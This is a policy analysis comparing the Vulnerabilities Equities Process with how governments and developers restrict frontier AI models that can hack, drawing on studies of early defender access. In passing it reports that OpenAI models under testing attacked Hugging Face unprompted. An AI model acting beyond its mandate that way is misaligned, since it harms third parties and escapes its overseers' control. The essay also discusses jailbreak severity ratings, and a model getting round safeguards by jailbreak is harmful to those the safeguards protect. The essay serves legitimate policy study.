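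Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The draft rates a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. These criteria resemble the questions in the VEP's annex about what an intruder could do with a flaw and how likely others are to rediscover it. Based on Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon jailbreak would score near the bottom on the first criterion. The scale is meant for deciding how urgently to repair a safeguard, and it doesn't set a score at which officials should withdraw a model.

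The government relied on the Commerce Department's existing power over exports and did not use Executive Order 14409. Ten days earlier, the president had signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement.

### Release decisions since June

On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Quartz reported that the company and the administration both considered the model about as capable as Mythos 5. OpenAI said this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. The administration cleared a broad launch in early July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI could hardly have refused the request after seeing what happened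 to Anthropic.

Staged access then continued without a public order requiring it. When OpenAI announced its Astra model, Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the model's most advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI had reason to be careful, because in July models it was testing had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, without being told to.

The Trump administration opened Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse in the Treasury where companies, infrastructure operators and agencies use AI to find, rank and patch security flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Executive Order 14409, which called for the clearinghouse, does not mention the VEP or specify what happens if an agency wants to keep a flaw found this way secret.

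### The order compared with the VEP charter

| | VEP | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An agency learns of a flaw that is new and not publicly known | A developer chooses to have a model assessed against a classified test |
| Deciding body | Equities Review Board, drawn from ten departments and offices | NSA director decides what counts as a covered model; the developer decides on release |
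| Default | Disclose, unless there is an overriding reason not to | Developer may release |
| Options in between | Advice without details, classified sharing, limits on use, indirect warning | Access for government, then for trusted partners |
| Time limits | Up to 13 business days before a contested case goes to the board; yearly review of restricted flaws | Up to 30 days of government access; no later review |
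| Appeal | Agencies can appeal through the National Security Council's process; software makers cannot | None |
| Reporting | Yearly report to Congress with a public appendix, both required by statute | None required |

The NSA has more power under the order than in the VEP, because its director only has to consult the other agencies before deciding. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called this "a significant institutional choice" because it puts an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial products. The order doesn't let the NSA withhold a model from the public the way the VEP's board can withhold a flaw from the software's maker. But if a developer agrees, the government's hackers can get a powerful new model up to a month before the hospitals and banks that need it for defense.

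The table describes the order as written, but the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were imposed outside it. The public has no list of criteria, deadline or stated default for those restrictions. Under the VEP charter, an agency that wants to keep a vulnerability secret must at least give its reasons to other agencies, some of which will probably disagree.

### Warning defenders about a new capability

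Nobody appears to have publicly proposed a VEP for AI capabilities. The security company Rapid7 comes closest. It wants the government to update the VEP and AI developers to disclose capabilities in a standard form, but it lists these as separate proposals. Most proposals borrow instead from coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw and the company that made the product both want it fixed, whereas the VEP exists because some of the agencies involved would rather exploit the flaw.

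The most developed early proposal is *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 66 experts. It proposes that Congress create a coordinator to receive reports of dangerous capabilities from developers, outside testers and independent researchers, and pass the serious ones to "defenders", meaning whoever could reduce the harm. For a capability that helps with biological weapons, the defenders might include companies that make DNA to order, which could screen their customers' requests.

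O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical cyber case. Partway through training, a company discovers that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA confirms the finding and alerts the National Security Council, while the company tightens its security against theft. Federal agencies and the company then use the model to find flaws for patching. A year later, a hostile state has a similar model and attacks, with little effect.

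Glasswing followed much of this plan, but Anthropic ran it and chose the defenders. The proposal would have brought in agencies earlier and reached defenders whom a company might overlook. The plan depends on attackers not knowing about the capability or not having a model that has it. The year of warning in the story is also an assumption, and a shorter lead would leave less time to patch.

A shorter version, the Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats*, lists the VEP among the existing mechanisms such a system could draw on. It proposed placing the coordinator in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, with a first-year budget of $8 million to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. The plan would not restrict what companies do with their models. But the bureau also administers export controls, and O'Brien and colleagues had found that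 fear of enforcement discourages reporting. Since the Fable 5 suspension, developers might hesitate to report dangerous capabilities to the bureau. President Trump has also repealed the 2023 order that made some of these reports compulsory.

The America First Policy Institute points out that staff at AI companies use new models for months before outsiders hear of them, and estimates that in early 2026 these models were about two months ahead of anything public. The June export controls named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not their successors, so foreign employees could have kept using a stronger, unannounced model. The institute suggests extending the voluntary framework to such models, compelling companies to give agencies access, or having companies report regularly, perhaps monthly, on their best internal capabilities. Regular reports would tell the government most of what it is missing without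 giving the NSA another hacking tool. That is a reason to prefer them if the aim is warning, but the institute also wants the agencies to have the tool.

### Public rules for staged access

In a 2026 paper for Aspen Digital, Vaibhav Garg and three colleagues at the cable company Comcast accept that developers should give some defenders early access, but object to developers alone choosing which ones. They propose "Responsible Advanced Access", with public rules on who is eligible, what participants must do in return, who gets access first, who coordinates, and what happens to those who misuse it. Technical details would stay secret.

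Their best argument is that an AI developer that picks its own partners will probably leave out some that matter, because no developer knows all the equipment that phone networks, power stations and banks depend on. A company left out also cannot tell whether the reason was low risk or a lack of connections, and its competitors may gain from finding their own flaws first. Comcast runs a communications network and would be a natural candidate for early access, so the proposal serves its interests, but that doesn't make the argument about missed partners wrong.

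Garg and colleagues mention government equities processes only in passing. They draw mainly on the history of coordinated disclosure, in which researchers and software makers moved from mutual suspicion to predictable rules. They want existing public-private committees to write the new rules and think licensing is unnecessary. This leaves open what happens when a developer ignores the rules, or when a committee of likely recipients limits access to its own members. Rapid7 would add independent verification of a model's abilities before a developer widens access, which would give the committee evidence beyond the developer's own claims.

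### Mandatory review before release

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that voluntary rules are inadequate because a company can stop following them. He wants an independent review of every frontier model before release, and a model that fails would not reach the public. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first. Decisions to block a model would have time limits and be reversible where possible, and reviewers would publish as much of their reasoning as they could.

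Sexton's main example is the suspension of Fable 5. Amazon's warning reached officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations, and they acted on it without comparing Fable 5 to other models. He asks whether they would have done the same to OpenAI, and suspects that Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon influenced them. Two weeks later, the administration also limited GPT-5.6, a comparable model from a company it favored, which weakens that suspicion. His complaint about unequal treatment still stands, though, because OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic was given only 90 minutes.

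He considers two possible reviewers. CAISI could do it, but its budget is $15 million, and he thinks it needs at least $100 million a year. It would also remain open to pressure from the White House. The government could instead license private auditors paid by the AI companies, but those auditors might approve things without real scrutiny.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, provides for such auditors. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model, including its use inside the company, on a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of its sponsors. Sexton objects that the bill does not require anyone to decide before launch whether a model is safe. A written finding would still be more than the public got in June. The Center for American Progress would go further and subject any restriction to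 court review and possibly a vote in Congress. Anthropic also wants binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

Five Democratic senators pressed for some of the same protections in August, asking the administration which agencies decide, whether independent experts take part and how a developer can appeal, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*.

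### Opposition to restricting access

The Stimson Center argues that these efforts address the wrong problem, because restrictions on a model last only until someone builds another as good. It cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. By that estimate, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. After that, neither a review board nor a list of trusted partners could control who uses the capability.

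The center would use the time to work on defense. Mythos can find flaws much faster than organizations can patch them, and many organizations already fall behind on the reports they receive. Yet the administration proposed cutting CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027. The center also fears that restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and agencies, and that foreign governments will turn to Chinese models after seeing Washington cut off their access overnight.

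But the center concedes that a temporary restriction "may have been the right choice for Mythos". Sexton also wants time limits and early access for defenders, so their remaining disagreement is about whether a permanent system of review would help or would drain money and attention from patching. Staged access and patching complement each other, because a head start helps only defenders who use it to fix their systems. The center's case is strongest against open-ended restrictions such as the June export controls, which took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners who were using it for defense.

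## Where the comparison between software flaws and AI capabilities holds and fails

A secret flaw and an unreleased hacking model raise a similar problem, because whoever holds either one gains an advantage while everyone else stays unprepared. The similarity weakens once the secret is out. The maker of the clinics' router can patch the password flaw after learning about it, but Anthropic's announcement that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws did not remove the model's ability to do so.

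### Whether anyone can repair the danger

AI developers often can't fix a fault in a model the way software makers fix a bug. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), which drew on a workshop of security specialists, lawyers and officials, explains why. Flaws in AI systems come from the interaction between training data and the training algorithm, so developers struggle to predict them before training the model. Removing a flaw may require expensive retraining, may make the model worse at ordinary tasks, or may be impossible. A fix for one version may not work on another that a customer has trained further. People may also disagree about whether something is a flaw. Sunglasses can defeat a facial recognition system, for example, but wearing them isn't normally an attack. Musser and colleagues expected developers to leave some systems online with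 known flaws and try to limit the damage.

They were writing about flaws in AI systems. The Fable 5 jailbreak is such a flaw and fits their account well, since Anthropic's new classifier also blocks some harmless requests. A dangerous capability is harder to remove than a jailbreak because it isn't a malfunction. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to hack. The ability came with better reasoning about code and greater autonomy, which customers pay for.

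Defenders can instead repair the software that a hacking model would attack, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) tests whether early access helped by comparing 13 organizations that had Mythos Preview (the 12 launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese companies that Anthropic's terms exclude. The paper counts the flaws publicly disclosed in each organization's products each month from October 2025 to September 2026. If disclosures in both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the extra growth in the Glasswing group is the effect of access.

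Disclosures in the Glasswing group more than doubled relative to the Chinese group. The average member disclosed 29 flaws a month before the launch and about 36 more a month after it. High-impact flaws increased about two and a half times, so the model was finding more than trivial bugs. When Mosk reran the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, he found no effect, which makes an older trend a less likely explanation.

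The results on attacks are harder to interpret. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing group's flaws within a month of disclosure. That share then fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese group, a decline Mosk calls "suggestive rather than established". But both before and after the launch, the group disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The 13 members had been disclosing 377 flaws a month, or 29 each, so 6.5 was about 1.7% of the total. If disclosures doubled to 754 and attackers still exploited 6.5, the share would halve without any attacks being prevented.

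Publishing hundreds more flaws a month could have given attackers new targets, especially as the number with public exploit code rose by about two thirds. Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws, but attacks are so rare that he can rule out only a doubling in attacks, not a moderate increase.

Mosk's comparison group is also awkward, because the Chinese companies in it are mostly smaller, have their own AI tools, and must report flaws to a government ministry within two days. Compared with 26 large companies outside China, the Glasswing group's disclosures rose by only about 40%, though that comparison stops in May 2026 and the effect grew in later months. He also cannot observe whether users installed the patches, which matters more now that AI can work out from a patch how to exploit the flaw it repairs. Schneier (2026) agrees with Microsoft that the time users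 have to install a patch has shrunk to "immediately".

The evidence is mixed on whether software makers can keep up. Mosk found that they took no longer than before to fix flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes on outside researchers' findings. *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) cites documents showing that Mythos was flagging bugs faster than Microsoft could fix them. It flagged hundreds, many of them critical, in products that included Teams and SharePoint. Both findings can be true, because flaws that Microsoft has neither fixed nor disclosed don't appear in Mosk's data.

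Glasswing is therefore decent evidence that a head start leads to repairs, but only weak evidence so far that it prevents attacks. It is also evidence only about hacking. If a model could help someone design a pathogen, screening DNA orders would help, but nobody could make people immune to it in a few weeks, the way a developer might patch software.

### How long a restriction lasts

The secret flaws in RAND's study stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average, while a lead in AI lasts months. The UK's AI Security Institute, which Mosk cites, found that two leading open-weight models from China performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. One of them, GLM-5.2, came out ten weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and had not caught up with it by then, scoring 21.4 on a CAISI exploit-writing test against 57.2 for Mythos Preview.

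Even seven months is only about a twelfth of RAND's average. The gap has probably narrowed since RAND's 2017 study, because AI now also shortens how long a flaw stays secret. Attackers also don't have to wait for an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview. Aspen Digital's *beyond model restrictions* reports that a researcher has already used the open-weight model Kimi K3 to find new flaws in real software.

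Four to seven months is enough time to install a patch, but it may not be enough to write all the patches needed. Anthropic reported that its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month, most of which they had not yet disclosed. Mosk's 13 organizations together disclosed about 470 additional flaws a month. At that pace, disclosing 10,000 flaws would take about 21 months, three times the upper end of the institute's range. This estimate is crude because other organizations may have found some of the 10,000, and because by June the group's pace had risen to more than four times its 2025 average. Even so, repairing a long backlog of flaws would take up much of the head start.

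Leaks can shorten it further. *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026) reports that at least one unauthorized group had gained access to Mythos Preview by May. Anthropic also warned that Chinese developers were using distillation, training a model to imitate another model's answers. A thief who copies an exploit keeps it, as the Williams case showed, but someone who gets into an account loses the model when the developer closes that account, unless they have also stolen the weights.

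Officials can tell when a restriction on a model has stopped working, because anyone can download a new open-weight model and test whether it has the same capability. A secret flaw is harder to monitor, since the NSA may never learn that a rival has found the same flaw in Windows. The VEP's yearly review would be far too slow for restrictions on models. If officials restricted a hacking model in January and reviewed the decision the following January, attackers could already have had an open equivalent for five months or more.

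### Who decides and who can check

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides which models are covered, and the agency can also use those models to find flaws. This extends the conflict that Landau saw in the agency's dual mission. Curry relates that officials told Bloomberg the NSA was already testing Mythos Preview on Microsoft software in the spring of 2026 and was impressed by the model's speed. The officials did not say which flaws the model had found or whether the NSA already knew of them.

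In June, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had sent about half a dozen engineers to the NSA to help it use Claude Mythos. Ferreira (2026) presented this work as offensive in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. In a Ukrainian summary, *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях*, Сизов (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether the agency was actively using the model for hacking. The government also has strong defensive reasons to want the model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that it had found flaws in classified American systems.

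If the NSA finds a new Windows flaw with Mythos and wants to keep it, the flaw should go to the Equities Review Board. The board would have good reason to expect Microsoft to find the flaw too, because Microsoft is searching the same product with the same model and can also read the source code. The usual argument for secrecy, that nobody else is likely to find the flaw, is much weaker here than for a flaw that took a specialist months to find by hand.

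Secrecy about the framework makes it hard for outsiders to check how the NSA handles its two roles. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable. She objects that the administration has kept the rules to itself, so nobody can distinguish a real procedure from officials doing as they please. She would judge any framework by whether developers, customers and members of Congress can answer these questions:

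- What makes a model subject to review?
- How long can the review last, and what happens when time runs out?
- Who decides which organizations get access, and by what criteria?
- How can a developer challenge a decision?
- What will the public learn, and when?

De Mooy wants restrictions on a model to lapse by default when the time limit expires, unless officials cite a legal power to extend them. Her precedent is export control. For decades, the government published thresholds, such as encryption key lengths, so that companies knew which rules applied to them, but kept its assessment methods classified. She notes that about 100 organizations have early access under unpublished criteria. She also cites a report that the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. Any such ban was incomplete, since CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2 in July.

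A Semafor column defends the secrecy, while conceding that it does little for public confidence. The column argues that the framework is really for giving the government a head start, which could help with both attack and defense and is "something you'd want to keep private anyway". It also argues that the government has no reliable safety test to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

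This is a good argument for keeping the test questions and results secret, but a poor one for hiding the deadlines, the appeal route or the criteria for access, since a foreign spy would gain little from knowing how a developer can appeal. Neither De Mooy nor the column mentions the VEP, but the VEP supports her on this point, because its charter is public while its decisions on individual flaws stay secret. The column also supports the critics' suspicion in one respect. If the framework exists partly to help government hackers, there is more reason for someone other than the NSA to check how the agency uses it.

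The precedent fits less well when a private company holds the capability. The agencies on the VEP's board can vote to make another agency disclose a flaw, but they cannot vote to make a company disclose one. Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese companies shows how much a developer can decide alone. By Mosk's account, the exclusion works like an export control. It also affects Americans who own Lenovo laptops or TP-Link routers, because neither maker could use Mythos to search its products for flaws. Outside researchers partly compensated by shifting to code that the model had not reached. An agency that spies on networks full of Chinese equipment, meanwhile, may benefit from the flaws that remain. A VEP board would weigh these interests against each other, but in this case Anthropic settled the matter through its terms of service.

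A company can also keep its best model to itself for a time. The America First Policy Institute pointed out that staff at AI companies use new models for months before outsiders hear of them. Unlike a stored exploit, which does nothing until someone uses or steals it, a model in use inside a company can cause harm by its own actions, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face during testing. When the VEP's board reviews a flaw, it mostly decides whether to withhold or disclose it, but with a model, somebody must also decide whether the company should be running it at all. The VEP's nearest equivalent is the board's power to limit how an agency uses a flaw, but the board can impose that limit only on government agencies.

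### Whether case-by-case review can keep up

Healey and Daniel worry about an "AI-driven flood of vulnerabilities". For example, if agencies using AI found 1,000 flaws a month and disagreed about one in ten, the Equities Review Board would have 100 cases at its monthly meeting. At ten minutes each, they would take almost 17 hours. Ten minutes is also very little time to work out how many hospitals run a product and whether they will install a patch.

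Even with a larger supply of flaws, the board might have a manageable number of cases if it reviewed only those that an agency actively wanted to keep. Agencies can report most flaws straight to the software makers without any review, and no agency has enough staff to turn 1,000 flaws a month into working operations. The software makers would then have to handle many more reports, and Microsoft's backlog suggests that some would struggle.

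The surge in newly found flaws may also be temporary. Ofonagoro reports the cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that software makers could use AI to find and patch flaws continuously, eventually leaving few for agencies and the brokers who supply them to exploit. Schneier expects the number of newly found flaws to keep rising, then fall as AI runs out of flaws to find, though he does not predict when. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was already measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

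Attackers showed no sign of running short of zero-days by September 2026. Mosk found that the Glasswing group still had about four a month that attackers exploited before disclosure, the same as before the launch. He points out that attackers had probably developed most of these exploits before April, so any decline would take longer to appear. A shortage would probably come first in products like Windows, whose makers have the best models, and much later in the clinics' router. It would also change what the board has to weigh, because each remaining exploit would be worth more to the agency that held it and harder to replace if given up.

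In one respect, case-by-case review suits AI models better than software flaws, because there are far fewer models to review. Only a handful reached the frontier of hacking ability between April and November 2026, so officials could spend weeks on each, which no board could do for thousands of flaws.

Deciding what counts as a case for review is harder with AI models than with software flaws. A flaw stays the same until someone changes the software, but a model's abilities can change after the review because further training is cheap compared with building the model. De Mooy argues that this makes the computing power used in training, a common legal threshold, only a rough screen. She adds that some dangers come from several models working together and sharing tools and data, so each might pass its own review while the combination would not. Reviewers would have to reassess a model whenever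 its developer made a substantial change, but under the current order they would learn of the change only if the developer chose to tell them.
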